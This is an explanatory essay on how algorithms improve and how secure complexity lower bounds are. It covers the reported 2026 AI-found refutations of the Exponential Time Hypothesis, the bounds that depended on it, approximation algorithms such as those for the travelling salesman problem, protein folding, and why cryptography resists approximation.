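In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) collected records of actual performance in SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (which includes planning and scheduling) and machine learning. She estimated that overall, gains from better software had been 50 to 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. For example, if faster computers had added 100 points to a program's rating at some game, better programming would have added another 50 to 100.

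Sherry and Thompson also found that progress came in large, infrequent jumps, while Grace found fairly smooth improvement on the scale of years. The difference makes sense if most of what she measured came from many small changes that don't change the growth rate.

Grace warned that many of her estimates were "optimistic rather than representative". People are more likely to write about a field when it is improving quickly, and some of her sources had chosen their examples to make a case for software. She trusted competitions more, because their organisers choose the tests before anyone knows the results. In her SAT data, solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions but by much more on problems that someone had picked afterwards. She also suspected that easily measured qualities improve faster than others. Her split between hardware and software is also rough, and for factoring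 she could not tell how much of the progress came from each.

### How both pictures can be true

Grace's sample probably overstates typical progress, but Sherry and Thompson's method leaves out much of the progress that users notice. Programs can still get faster after the upper and lower bounds for a problem meet, even though the growth rate can't improve. If a programmer makes a merge sort program five times faster, Sherry and Thompson would record no improvement. By the measure in their earlier draft, hardware became about 50,000 times faster between 1978 and 2017, or 32 percent a year. At that rate, a fivefold speedup equals about six years of hardware progress.

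Performance tests also rarely use worst-case inputs. SAT is NP-complete, so under Liu's rule its bounds would count as matched. The solvers in Grace's data still got faster from one competition to the next, because the competitions used particular formulas rather than the hardest possible ones.

Another source of gains is that people often don't use the best algorithm available. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a LessWrong post, gives several examples from its author's own programming. In one, Facebook had published a method for estimating how close a person is to various friends from the connections among them. The method took O(n⁴) time as written, and the author found a way to do it in O(n²). For someone with 500 friends, that is 250,000 times fewer steps, ignoring constant factors. The author also reports speedups of more than a thousandfold from fixing algorithms in scikit-learn,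 a widely used machine learning library. These are one programmer's anecdotes, and dramatic cases are easier to remember than ordinary ones. But gains like these are possible even when the best possible algorithm has already been found, because programmers only need to start using known methods.

### How much do constant factors matter?

Sherry and Thompson ignore constant factors when they calculate their rates of improvement. These rates would be too high if algorithms with better growth rates usually had much larger constant factors. To check this, they needed step counts, but only 11 percent of the papers gave one, so they worked out the counts from the papers' pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. For instance, the pseudocode for counting sort loops through the data four times, so its running time of O(n) becomes 4n steps. They were able to do this for the first and last algorithms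 in 65 percent of the families.

For inputs of a million items, the gains were nearly identical with and without the constant factors. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constant factor even shrank by 28 percent on average. The researchers concede that the remaining families could be different, because complicated algorithms are both harder to count and more likely to have large constant factors. Their main example is the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, published in 1990. As far as they knew, nobody had implemented it or its successors, because the constant factors are so large.

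The check supports their use of growth rates to compare old algorithms with new ones on large inputs. Suppose an algorithm that takes 20·n·log₂ n steps replaces one that takes n². On 1,000 items, the new algorithm is only 5 times faster, because the factor of 20 cancels most of the gain. On a million items it is about 2,500 times faster, and on a billion about 1.7 million times.

Constant factors are still important in computing generally. When the growth rate stays the same, a smaller constant factor is the only way to speed up the worst case on large inputs. Nearly half of the families in the survey have been in roughly this position since their first algorithm, and every family whose upper and lower bounds match is in it permanently. Pseudocode step counts are also a poor measure of running time. Two programs with the same step count can run at very different speeds if one keeps its data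 close to the processor and the other repeatedly waits for main memory, which Rome and colleagues identify as a common bottleneck.

Cutting the constant factor of an n log n program tenfold makes it about ten times faster, whether it handles a thousand items or a billion. Replacing an n² algorithm with an n log n one saves more as the data grow, but once the upper and lower bounds meet at n log n, no further improvement in the growth rate is possible for that problem.

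## How secure are the lower bounds themselves?

Matching bounds settle a problem's growth rate only if the lower bound is true. The lower bound for comparison sorting is certain, but bounds that depend on P ≠ NP are less so. Many of the sharper bounds depended on stronger conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted two of the most widely used of those conjectures.

### What theorists have proved outright

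Proofs of lower bounds that assume no conjecture mostly rely on a few simple arguments. One is based on counting possible outcomes, as in the bound for sorting. Another is that an algorithm must read its input, which gives the bounds that Liu calls trivial. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a more powerful result, the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that computers can solve more problems with more time.

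To see why, take a procedure R whose input is the text of a program, n characters long. R runs the program on that text for up to n² steps. R answers "no" if the program answers "yes" within that limit, and "yes" otherwise. Suppose some program D always gives the same answer as R in at most n² steps. When R is given D's text, D finishes within the limit and R gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. So no program can do R's job in n² steps. R itself takes somewhat longer, because simulating one step of a program takes several steps, but n³ steps are enough once n is large.

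The same argument, with an exponential limit in place of n², shows that some problems take exponential time. One is deciding whether a given program stops within t steps, where t is written in decimal. A 30-digit t fits on one line, but running the program could take nearly 10^30 steps, and no method avoids this kind of growth for every program.

These problems all involve predicting what an arbitrary program will do. To prove the same for SAT, theorists would have to show that short formulas can encode such long computations, which nobody has done. Fortnow conceded in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacked the tools to prove strong unconditional lower bounds. At the time, nobody had shown that SAT takes even n² steps on an ordinary computer, while every known algorithm took exponential time in the worst case. That gap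 explains why so many of the bounds in Liu's survey are trivial or conditional.

Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a stronger outright bound on 23 November 2026, but in a restricted model. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the result as a warm-up to P ≠ NP that theorists had wanted since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is defined much like the determinant but without the minus signs. The determinant takes only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Anthropic showed that the permanent takes at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), which eventually exceeds every polynomial, but very slowly. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound for a matrix with 1,000 rows is about 500,000 operations, less than n². The best known method takes about 2^1000, or 10^301, operations.

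### Conjectures that give sharper bounds

P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial running times for SAT. Running times of 2^√n and 2^n are both consistent with it, but at n = 100 the first is 1,024 steps and the second is about 10^30. Theorists needed a stronger assumption to say which of these to expect.

The usual choice concerned 3-SAT, which is like a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Kovacs-Deak (2021) lists faster algorithms, including one that takes about 1.33^n steps and one that makes random choices and takes about 1.308^n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that the base of this exponential cannot be brought arbitrarily close to 1. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some constant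 c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) time. Since 1.308^n equals 2^(0.387n), c could be at most about 0.387 if the conjecture also covers algorithms that use randomness.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which each rule can name up to k switches. An algorithm by Paturi and others takes about 2^(n − n/k) steps for n switches. That is 2^(0.67n) for k = 3, 2^(0.9n) for k = 10 and 2^(0.99n) for k = 100, so the saving almost disappears as the rules get longer. SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm can avoid this, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) time.

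Conjectures this precise let researchers derive precise bounds for other problems. Cygan, Dell and colleagues (2012) wrote that they wanted tools to "explain why we are stuck" on problems where exponential algorithms had stopped improving. SETH also implies bounds for problems in P, which P ≠ NP can't do.

### From SAT to edit distance

The edit distance between two strings is the fewest single-letter edits that turn one into the other, which is 3 for "kitten" and "sitting". The standard algorithm fills in a table with one cell for each pair of positions, so it takes O(n²) time for two strings of length n. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that if SETH is true, no algorithm computes edit distance in O(n^(2−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0, which rules out O(n^1.99), for example.

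The argument starts with a k-SAT formula whose N variables are split into two halves. Each half has 2^(N/2) possible true/false assignments. Each of these half-assignments gets a row of zeros and ones, with one entry per clause (a clause is one of the formula's rules). The entry is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies that clause and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose a formula has two clauses, "x₁ or x₃ or x₄" and "not x₁, or x₂, or not x₃". Setting x₁ true and x₂ false satisfies the first clause but not the second, so its row is (0, 1), where a 1 marks a clause that this half of the assignment doesn't satisfy. In the other half, setting x₃ and x₄ both false gives (1, 0). No position has a 1 in both rows, so each clause is satisfied by at least one half, and together the halves satisfy the formula. If x₃ is true instead, the second row becomes (0, 1). Both rows then have a 1 for the second clause,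 so the combined assignment doesn't satisfy it.

The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some row from the first list and some row from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Finding such a pair is called the orthogonal vectors problem. With 40 variables, each list has about a million rows, so comparing every pair takes about 10^12 comparisons, the same as trying all 2^40 assignments. But an algorithm that could find such a pair in two lists of n rows each in n^1.9 time would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95N) time for every k, since n is 2^(N/2). Under SETH, this is impossible for some k.

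Backurs and Indyk then turned the rows into strings. They replaced each 0 or 1 with a short string, chosen so that aligning two of them takes extra edits only when both stand for 1. Padding around each row limits the number of edits, so every clashing pair of rows takes the same number to align and every other pair takes fewer. They joined the rows of the first list into one long string and those of the second into another, with more padding so that any row in one can line up with any row in the other. The edit distance between the two long strings is below a known threshold exactly when the formula has a solution. The strings are only slightly longer than the lists, so an n^1.9 algorithm for edit distance would again be fast enough to refute SETH.

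### How the conjectures fell

An internal OpenAI model found a proof that ETH is false on 16 October 2026, and the next day a formal version passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Zhang (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*, gives these dates and notes that OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Anthropic's own refutation bears the date of the announcement. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

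2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for k-SAT with any fixed k, and the algorithms even count the solutions. The exponent is n times log log n / √log n, up to a constant factor. That fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c > 0. Theorists call such a running time subexponential and write it as 2^o(n).

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's AI-written manuscripts as "raw research data" and explains that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For ETH, it approached Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the conjecture. Xu (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo found the first version completely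 unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

In their *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*, the three examiners invited other theorists to join them, but cautioned that their participation did not certify the result. They planned for a working group to write a proof that people can read in full, with an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and one in person in 2027. Within two days of the announcement, Fortnow had already pointed readers of Computational Complexity to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali.

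A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its premises, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what it should. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien did this in a short note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

### Whether anyone can use the algorithm

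Nobody can use these algorithms to solve a real formula faster. Even if the constant hidden in the exponent is 1, the running time for a million variables is about 2^(0.97n), far longer than the older 2^(0.387n). The new exponent becomes smaller than the old one only when n passes about 2^550, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

The actual thresholds are much higher. Szeider calculated them from the choices in OpenAI's paper and found that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The simpler version in the main text does no better than exhaustive search until the input has 2^(10^10) variables.

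Later work has lowered the thresholds, but not to anything practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines a family of such algorithms and estimates that none helps with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, whatever constants the designer picks. Improvement is probably so slow because the exponent per variable, leaving out the log log n, is proportional to 1/√log n. Halving that exponent requires quadrupling log n, for example by going from a million variables to 10^24.

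### What happened to the bounds that depended on them

SETH, the stronger conjecture, was disproved along with ETH. Researchers had used the two conjectures in hundreds of papers, and Brunner and colleagues quote a *WIRED* headline describing decades of computer science research as "irrelevant". The effect on individual bounds varies widely.

| Problem | What ETH or SETH implied | After the refutation |
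|---|---|---|
| Clique, n vertices | No 2^o(n) algorithm | False |
| Cluster Editing, k changes | No 2^o(k) algorithm, even allowing a polynomial factor | False |
| Hamiltonian cycle in a planar graph, n vertices | No 2^o(√n) algorithm | Original bound lost its support, but a slightly weaker one follows from an older conjecture |
| Edit distance, length n | No n^(2−ε) algorithm | Lost its support from SETH, but also follows from a conjecture that is still open |

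Clique inherits the new running time because 3-SAT formulas can express it compactly. So does Vertex Cover, the task of finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network. Extending the result to Cluster Editing took more work. The task is to add or remove at most k links so that a network splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Researchers had conjectured that it has a subexponential algorithm, and others then showed that it doesn't if ETH holds. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now shows that it does, using a new translation into 3-SAT whose formulas grow only linearly with k.

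The refutation doesn't seem to extend to some related problems. If the chosen points must also form a connected network, the natural translation needs about n log n variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the refutation then gives no subexponential algorithm. The exponent in the new running time becomes about n·√log n·log log n, which is larger than n, so trying every set of points would be faster.

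The refutation doesn't provide a faster edit distance algorithm. Backurs and Indyk's reduction turns formulas into strings, so a fast edit distance algorithm would give a fast SAT algorithm, but not the reverse. Their bound may well be true. It can also rest on a different conjecture, which Cygan and colleagues proposed and Brunner and colleagues describe as still open. Under this conjecture, no algorithm solves SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) time, times a polynomial in the number of clauses, when clauses can be of any length. The new algorithms need a fixed clause length, but the reduction doesn't, because a clause takes up one position in each row however long it is. Still, the conjecture looks less secure now that the one most closely related to it has been refuted.

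The result doesn't affect the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The new running time still grows faster than every polynomial, and the algorithms don't give subexponential methods for NP problems in general. Fortnow notes that such methods would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) time, which the result doesn't come close to.

In *Nondeterministic extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and consequences for non-reducibility*, Carmosino, Gao and colleagues (2015) studied a version of SETH that also covers algorithms allowed to guess. They proved that refuting this version would give new lower bounds on the size of circuits (networks of logic gates). An ordinary algorithm that solves k-SAT in subexponential time would refute it too, and so would prove that some other computation needs larger circuits than anyone had shown.

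### Rebuilding on older conjectures

Brunner and colleagues propose going back to a conjecture that Stearns, one of the discoverers of the time hierarchy theorem, published with Harry Hunt in 1990. Their Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) is that no algorithm solves SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. Refuting SH would take an algorithm that divides the exponent by a power of the input size. The new algorithms divide it by roughly √log n. For n = 10^100, √log n is about 18, while even a small power such as n^0.1 is ten billion.

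Most reductions that worked with ETH also work with SH. For example, a standard reduction turns a formula of size s into a planar graph (one that can be drawn without crossing lines) with n ≈ s² vertices. The graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every vertex once, exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that found the route in 2^(n^0.49) time would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(s^0.98) time, which SH rules out. The same argument rules out n^0.499 or any other power below one half as the exponent, whereas ETH ruled out every exponent that grows more slowly than √n.

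The drawback is that SH can't distinguish running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor, such as 2^n and 2^(n log n). For n = 1,000, the second exponent is about ten times as large, so a bound that ignores this factor misses a large difference. Szeider has suggested a separate conjecture for some of these cases. SH also can't replace SETH for edit distance, because an n^1.9 algorithm would solve SAT in 2^(0.95N) time, which SH permits.

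Another group of results uses the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1]. The conjecture is roughly that no algorithm finds a clique of k vertices in time f(k)·n^c, where f can be any function but the exponent c must be the same for every k. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives running-time bounds from this conjecture instead of ETH. Bounds based on unrelated conjectures, such as those about the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, do not depend on ETH or SETH.

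Brunner and colleagues also list weaker conjectures to use if SH fails. The list ends with the case P = NP, where they write that researchers could study the exponent of the polynomial running time.

### What a conjectured limit tells a forecaster

In his 2016 post, Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions as strong as SETH, but he wrote that computer scientists "will not likely disprove these assumptions in the near future". He considered that a good reason to treat problems like edit distance as extremely hard. The prediction about SETH held for ten years.

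The prediction was reasonable, because the evidence for a conjectured lower bound is largely that capable people have looked for a faster algorithm and not found one. The strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched, and AI systems are now searching too. Two companies had refutations of ETH within days of each other, which suggests that models of that generation were capable of finding the result, even though people had failed to find it since 1999. A forecast to 2030 therefore shouldn't assume that searches will keep failing because those by human researchers failed before 2026.

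More searching can also make a limit more credible. In November 2026, AI found the lower-bound proofs for the permanent and matrix multiplication, as well as the long-sought algorithm for linear programming. If AI systems search hard for a faster edit distance algorithm and still find nothing better than n², there will be more reason to believe in the quadratic bound. But companies announce the conjectures their models settle and seldom mention the ones they try and fail to settle, so outsiders can't tell how much failure there has been.

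Disproving a conjectured limit may not change practical computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) mentions another AI result from that autumn, an algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The usual method takes O(n log n) time, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that saves less than a billionth of the steps if the constant factors are equal. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but thinks the ideas behind such results will have practical value once people understand them.

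The refutation would not have made a 2025 prediction based on ETH wrong about the worst-case running time of 3-SAT on real computers. A more ordinary discovery, a faster exponential-time algorithm, could have. ETH never ruled out an algorithm that takes, say, 1.05^n steps, which could handle about five and a half times as many variables in the worst case as a 1.308^n algorithm in the same number of steps.

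## When does approximating or changing a hard problem help?

A faster exact algorithm is only one way to make progress on a hard problem. Most hardness results apply to algorithms that must answer the original question exactly, with certainty, on every possible input. Gwern lists several ways round such results, and most of them amount to giving up one of these requirements:

- A program can give up exactness. Every known method of computing edit distance takes close to n² steps, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an OpenAI model, includes a way to approximate it in almost linear time.
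- It can give up certainty. To check a claimed product of two matrices with N rows, a program can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes about N² steps. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it passes 40 such checks less than once in a trillion tries.
- It can give up generality. SAT is NP-complete, but a linear-time algorithm solves every formula whose clauses have at most two variables.
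- It can give up good performance in the worst case. Quicksort takes about n² steps on its worst inputs, yet it usually sorts faster than merge sort.
- Its users can change the original question. A warehouse robot that steers badly by sight can follow barcodes on the floor.

For NP-hard problems, giving up certainty probably helps least, since most theorists expect that randomness alone can't make them solvable in polynomial time. Any of the other four concessions can make an intractable problem easy. Theorists know most about giving up exactness, because they can often prove how much error an efficient algorithm can't avoid.

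### How close an approximation can get

An algorithm's approximation ratio is a guaranteed limit on how many times worse its answer can be than the best one. Vertex Cover, the problem of finding the fewest points that touch every link in a network, has a simple algorithm with a ratio of 2. It picks any link with no chosen endpoint, chooses both endpoints, and repeats until no such link remains. The picked links share no endpoints, so any solution needs a different point for each one. The algorithm chooses two points per picked link, so it chooses at most twice the minimum.

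NP-hardness alone doesn't show whether a better approximation ratio is possible, because some problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to solve almost exactly. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in 1992, showed that for many problems even a close approximation is hard to find. The only mistake in an ordinary proof can be in a single line, so a reader has to check all of it. By the PCP theorem, anyone with a solution to a SAT formula can write a longer proof that a solution exists, in a format that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and if the formula has no solution, it rejects any supposed proof at least half the time.

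Each possible check is a rule about a few bits of the proof. If the formula has a solution, some proof satisfies every rule. If it doesn't, every attempted proof breaks at least half of them. An algorithm that could estimate how many rules can be satisfied at once, accurately enough to tell these two cases apart, would solve SAT. So for many NP-hard problems, getting within a certain percentage of the best answer is as hard as finding the best answer.

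For some problems, theorists know exactly how good an approximation a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, assuming P ≠ NP. MAX-3SAT asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses of a formula as possible. If each clause has three different variables, setting every variable by a coin toss fails a clause only when all three come out wrong, which happens one time in eight. The average assignment therefore satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, or 87.5 percent, and a simple algorithm can always find one that does at least as well. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, such as 88 percent, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

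Set cover has an approximation threshold that rises with the size of the input. Suppose a city wants to build as few fire stations as possible, with each of its n streets within reach of at least one. The greedy algorithm always builds the station that reaches the most uncovered streets. If the best plan uses k stations, those k sites could cover all of the remaining streets, so at least one of them covers at least 1/k of what remains. Each new station therefore leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the uncovered streets still uncovered, and after about k·ln n stations (ln is the natural logarithm) every street is covered. The greedy plan thus uses at most about ln n times as many stations as the best plan, or 13.8 times as many for a million streets. Uriel Feige proved in the 1990s that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this guarantee by a fixed percentage, under an assumption slightly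 stronger than P ≠ NP. Irit Dinur and David Steurer later showed that P ≠ NP is enough.

Both thresholds describe worst cases, so they rule out a better guarantee for all inputs but not better results on particular ones. Håstad's proof constructs formulas on which an 88 percent guarantee would solve an NP-complete problem, but the formulas that engineers write may be nothing like them. On a real street map, the greedy plan may need only a few percent more stations than the best one.

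In October 2026, AI systems weakened some limits of this kind and strengthened others. Limits that depended on ETH lost their basis when Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and OpenAI's parallel result refuted it, but the thresholds for MAX-3SAT and set cover don't depend on ETH. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture as the idea that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation would be acceptable.

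In a unique game, each rule connects two variables, and the value of either determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every rule, finding it is easy, because a program can try each value for one variable and use the rules to work out the others. This method can fail if even a few rules conflict with the rest. The proof shows, for example, that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99 percent of the rules can be satisfied at once from games in which at most 1 percent can.

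Aaronson notes that this settles many other problems. For each, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard technique called semidefinite programming. One is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known algorithm guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a separate proof that any higher guarantee is NP-hard, and another that any ratio below 2 is NP-hard for Vertex Cover. If P ≠ NP, no future software will give a better worst-case guarantee for Vertex Cover than the simple algorithm above, except by an amount that shrinks toward zero as networks grow.

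### The traveling salesman's three maps

How well an algorithm can approximate the shortest tour depends on which distances the problem allows.

| Version | Distances allowed | Best guaranteed ratio in polynomial time | What P ≠ NP rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any | None | Every fixed ratio |
| Metric | A direct trip is never longer than a detour | 1.5, less about 10^-34 | Any ratio below 123/122 |
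| Planar | Straight lines on a flat map | Any ratio above 1 | An exact algorithm |

In the general travelling salesman problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within even 1,000 times the shortest length, unless P = NP. Deciding whether a round trip can visit each of n towns once using only existing roads is NP-complete. Suppose every existing road has length 1 and every missing road has length 1,000n. If the round trip exists, its length is n, while any tour that uses a missing road is longer than 1,000n. An algorithm with a ratio of 1,000 would therefore have to find the round trip, which would solve the NP-complete problem. The same argument works for any other fixed ratio.

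Those costs are artificial, because a traveler would never pay 1,000n for a direct trip when a detour costs a few units. The metric version of the problem rules them out. In the 1970s, Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found an algorithm for this version with a ratio of 1.5. It starts with the cheapest set of links that connects all the cities. These links cost less than the shortest tour, because removing one link from the tour leaves the cities connected.

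The links don't yet form a round trip, which enters and leaves each city equally often and so needs an even number of links at every city. The algorithm therefore pairs up the cities with an odd number of links and joins each pair, keeping the total added length as short as possible. The shortest tour visits these cities in some order. One way to pair them is to join the first to the second, the third to the fourth, and so on. Another is to join the second to the third, the fourth to the fifth, and so on, with the last joined to the first. Together these two pairings are no longer than the tour, so the shorter one is at most half its length. The original and added links total at most 1.5 times the length of the shortest tour, and the traveler can skip any city already visited without making the trip longer.

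Progress on this guarantee has been very slow. According to *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (2026), Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan recently became the first to improve on 1.5 for metric distances, by a little more than 10^-36, and later work raised the improvement to about 10^-34. If the shortest tour is 10,000 kilometers long, this lowers the guaranteed maximum by about a trillionth of the width of a proton. The result was an important theoretical advance, but the improvement is too small to matter in practice. Karpinski, Lampis and Schmied proved in 2015 that a ratio below 123/122 is NP-hard to guarantee. The best possible guarantee could therefore allow an error of from 0.8 percent to almost 50 percent.

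The shortest tour is much easier to approximate when the cities lie on a flat map. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in the 1990s that a polynomial-time algorithm can then get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour. Li and colleagues report that researchers have since cut the running time to linear in the number of cities, although with large constant factors.

In practice, people get much closer to the shortest tour than the metric guarantee suggests. By 2007, a heuristic had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that Gwern reports is within 0.0474 percent of the shortest. That tour has 22 times as many stops as the 85,900-stop problem, whose exact solution took 136 years of processor time and required analysis designed for that particular map.

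Researchers can put an upper limit on this error without knowing the shortest tour. They usually write the problem as yes-or-no decisions about which links to use, and then allow fractions, so that a solution can use half of one link and half of another. The best solution to this easier problem, called a relaxation, can't be longer than the shortest real tour, so its length is a lower bound. If a heuristic finds a tour 0.05 percent above the bound, the tour is at most 0.05 percent too long. For metric distances, nobody has found a map where the shortest tour is at least 4/3 times this bound, though nobody has proved that none exists. *The Cloven Traveling Salesman* (2025) explains that the relaxation also leads to approximation algorithms.

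A guarantee calculated afterwards for one map can therefore be far stronger than any guarantee that covers all maps in advance. But the worst cases do exist. Vercesi and Buchanan's *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (2026) constructs maps on which the solution time of Concorde, a leading exact solver, grows exponentially. Such solvers add constraints to rule out answers made up of separate loops, and on these maps the number of constraints they need grows exponentially with the number of cities. Yet the relaxation's lower bound is still extremely close to the length of the shortest tour, and most of the difficulty is in proving that a very good tour is the best one.

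### How often approximation helps

Approximation may help more with Traveling Salesman than with most problems. To find out how often approximation helps, Li and colleagues collected 332 approximation algorithms for the 118 problem families that Rome and colleagues used in their survey of memory. For each problem, they compared the growth rates of the best approximate and best exact algorithms.

Approximation gave a substantially better growth rate for about 20 percent of the problems. Between a quarter and a third of the intractable problems went from superpolynomial to polynomial running time. The share of problems with a linear-time algorithm rose from 35 to 43 percent, which matters for very large data sets. Few of the gains were moderate. Between 85 and 90 percent of the problems saw no noticeable speedup, depending on the input size and the error allowed, while several improved by more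 than 1,000 percent a year.

Users seldom have to accept a large error to get these gains. Three quarters of the problems with approximation algorithms have one that can get as close to the exact answer as the user likes, though closer answers take more time. When the researchers allowed errors larger than a constant, only set cover moved into a faster class.

Approximation seems to have helped with most of the problems for which it could be assessed. The 20 percent figure is a share of all 118 problems, or about 24, but only 28 had approximation algorithms that could be assessed. For 60 of the others, there were no approximation algorithms to collect, partly because many of these problems have yes-or-no answers, such as whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, and a yes or no can't be approximately right. For the remaining 30, the only approximation algorithms had no analysed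 guarantee or running time, or solved a variant outside the survey.

A neural network of a given size does a limited number of calculations per answer, so the time hierarchy theorem implies that there are problems it can only approximate. Li and colleagues reason that if few textbook problems have approximation algorithms with guarantees, and if those problems are representative of what people want to compute, then many of the functions that neural networks learn will lack guarantees too. In that case, they conclude, replacing a conventional algorithm with such a network could make a system less robust.

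They are probably right that learned functions will often lack guarantees, but route planning is better evidence for this than their survey. A network that learns to plan routes from examples has no proven approximation ratio, even though good approximation algorithms for routes exist. Their conclusion about robustness is harder to support. The survey excluded methods with unanalysed guarantees by design, including the heuristic that found the 1.9-million-city tour, so it can't show how well those methods work.

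People can also control errors without a proven guarantee. A dispatcher can compare a proposed route with a lower bound on route length for the same map and reject it if it exceeds the bound by too much. When no such check exists, an engineer can test the model on a random sample. If it makes no serious mistakes in 10,000 cases, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that it makes them in fewer than 0.03 percent of cases of that kind. This figure no longer applies if customers start sending different cases or an attacker looks for ones where the model fails, but a proven ratio would still hold. The lack of a guarantee therefore matters most where the inputs change, an opponent chooses them, or nobody can check the answers.

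### Proteins and the question biologists asked

In a post that Gwern quotes, Naam gave some cases of protein folding as examples of exponentially difficult problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that a simplified form of the problem is NP-hard. In their version, the chain lies on a cubic grid and some of its units avoid water. For any sequence, an algorithm has to find the fold with the lowest energy, which is the one that puts the most water-avoiding units next to each other.

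DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a 2020 blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them. It did this without solving the NP-hard problem. It learned from shapes that laboratories had already determined, and it compares each new protein with related ones from other species. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so related sequences contain clues to the shape that a single sequence doesn't.

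Natural proteins are also an unusual sample of the possible sequences. A protein that took centuries to fold would be useless to a cell, so evolution has favored sequences that fold quickly and reliably. The sequences in an NP-hardness proof encode some other hard problem and have not been selected for folding. Biologists also don't always want the fold with the lowest energy, since some natural proteins function in a different shape.

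The drawbacks of changing the question are that predictions tend to be less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and that AlphaFold doesn't prove that no fold with lower energy exists. Still, the hardness that Naam pointed to, though real, did not prevent an enormous gain on the question biologists were asking.

### Cryptography

Code-breakers have far fewer ways to make their problem easier. To set up one common kind of encryption, a computer chooses two large prime numbers at random and publishes their product. Anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages. A guess that is 1 percent away from the right prime decrypts nothing, whereas a tour that is 1 percent too long is still useful. The attacker also can't switch to a number that is easier to factor, because the defender chose the number that protects the messages.

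NP-hardness isn't enough to protect an encryption system, since a problem can be NP-hard even if most of its inputs are easy. If one key in a hundred were easy to break, an attacker could read the messages of 1 percent of users. The designer needs a problem that is hard for nearly every key the system might generate, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP implies that such problems exist.

Spies can avoid the mathematical problem of factoring. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the mail to plant bugs in them, and has stolen keys instead of calculating them. The difficulty of factoring is often one of the less important influences on a system's security. But an attacker who has only the published key and the encrypted message still has to solve the mathematical problem.

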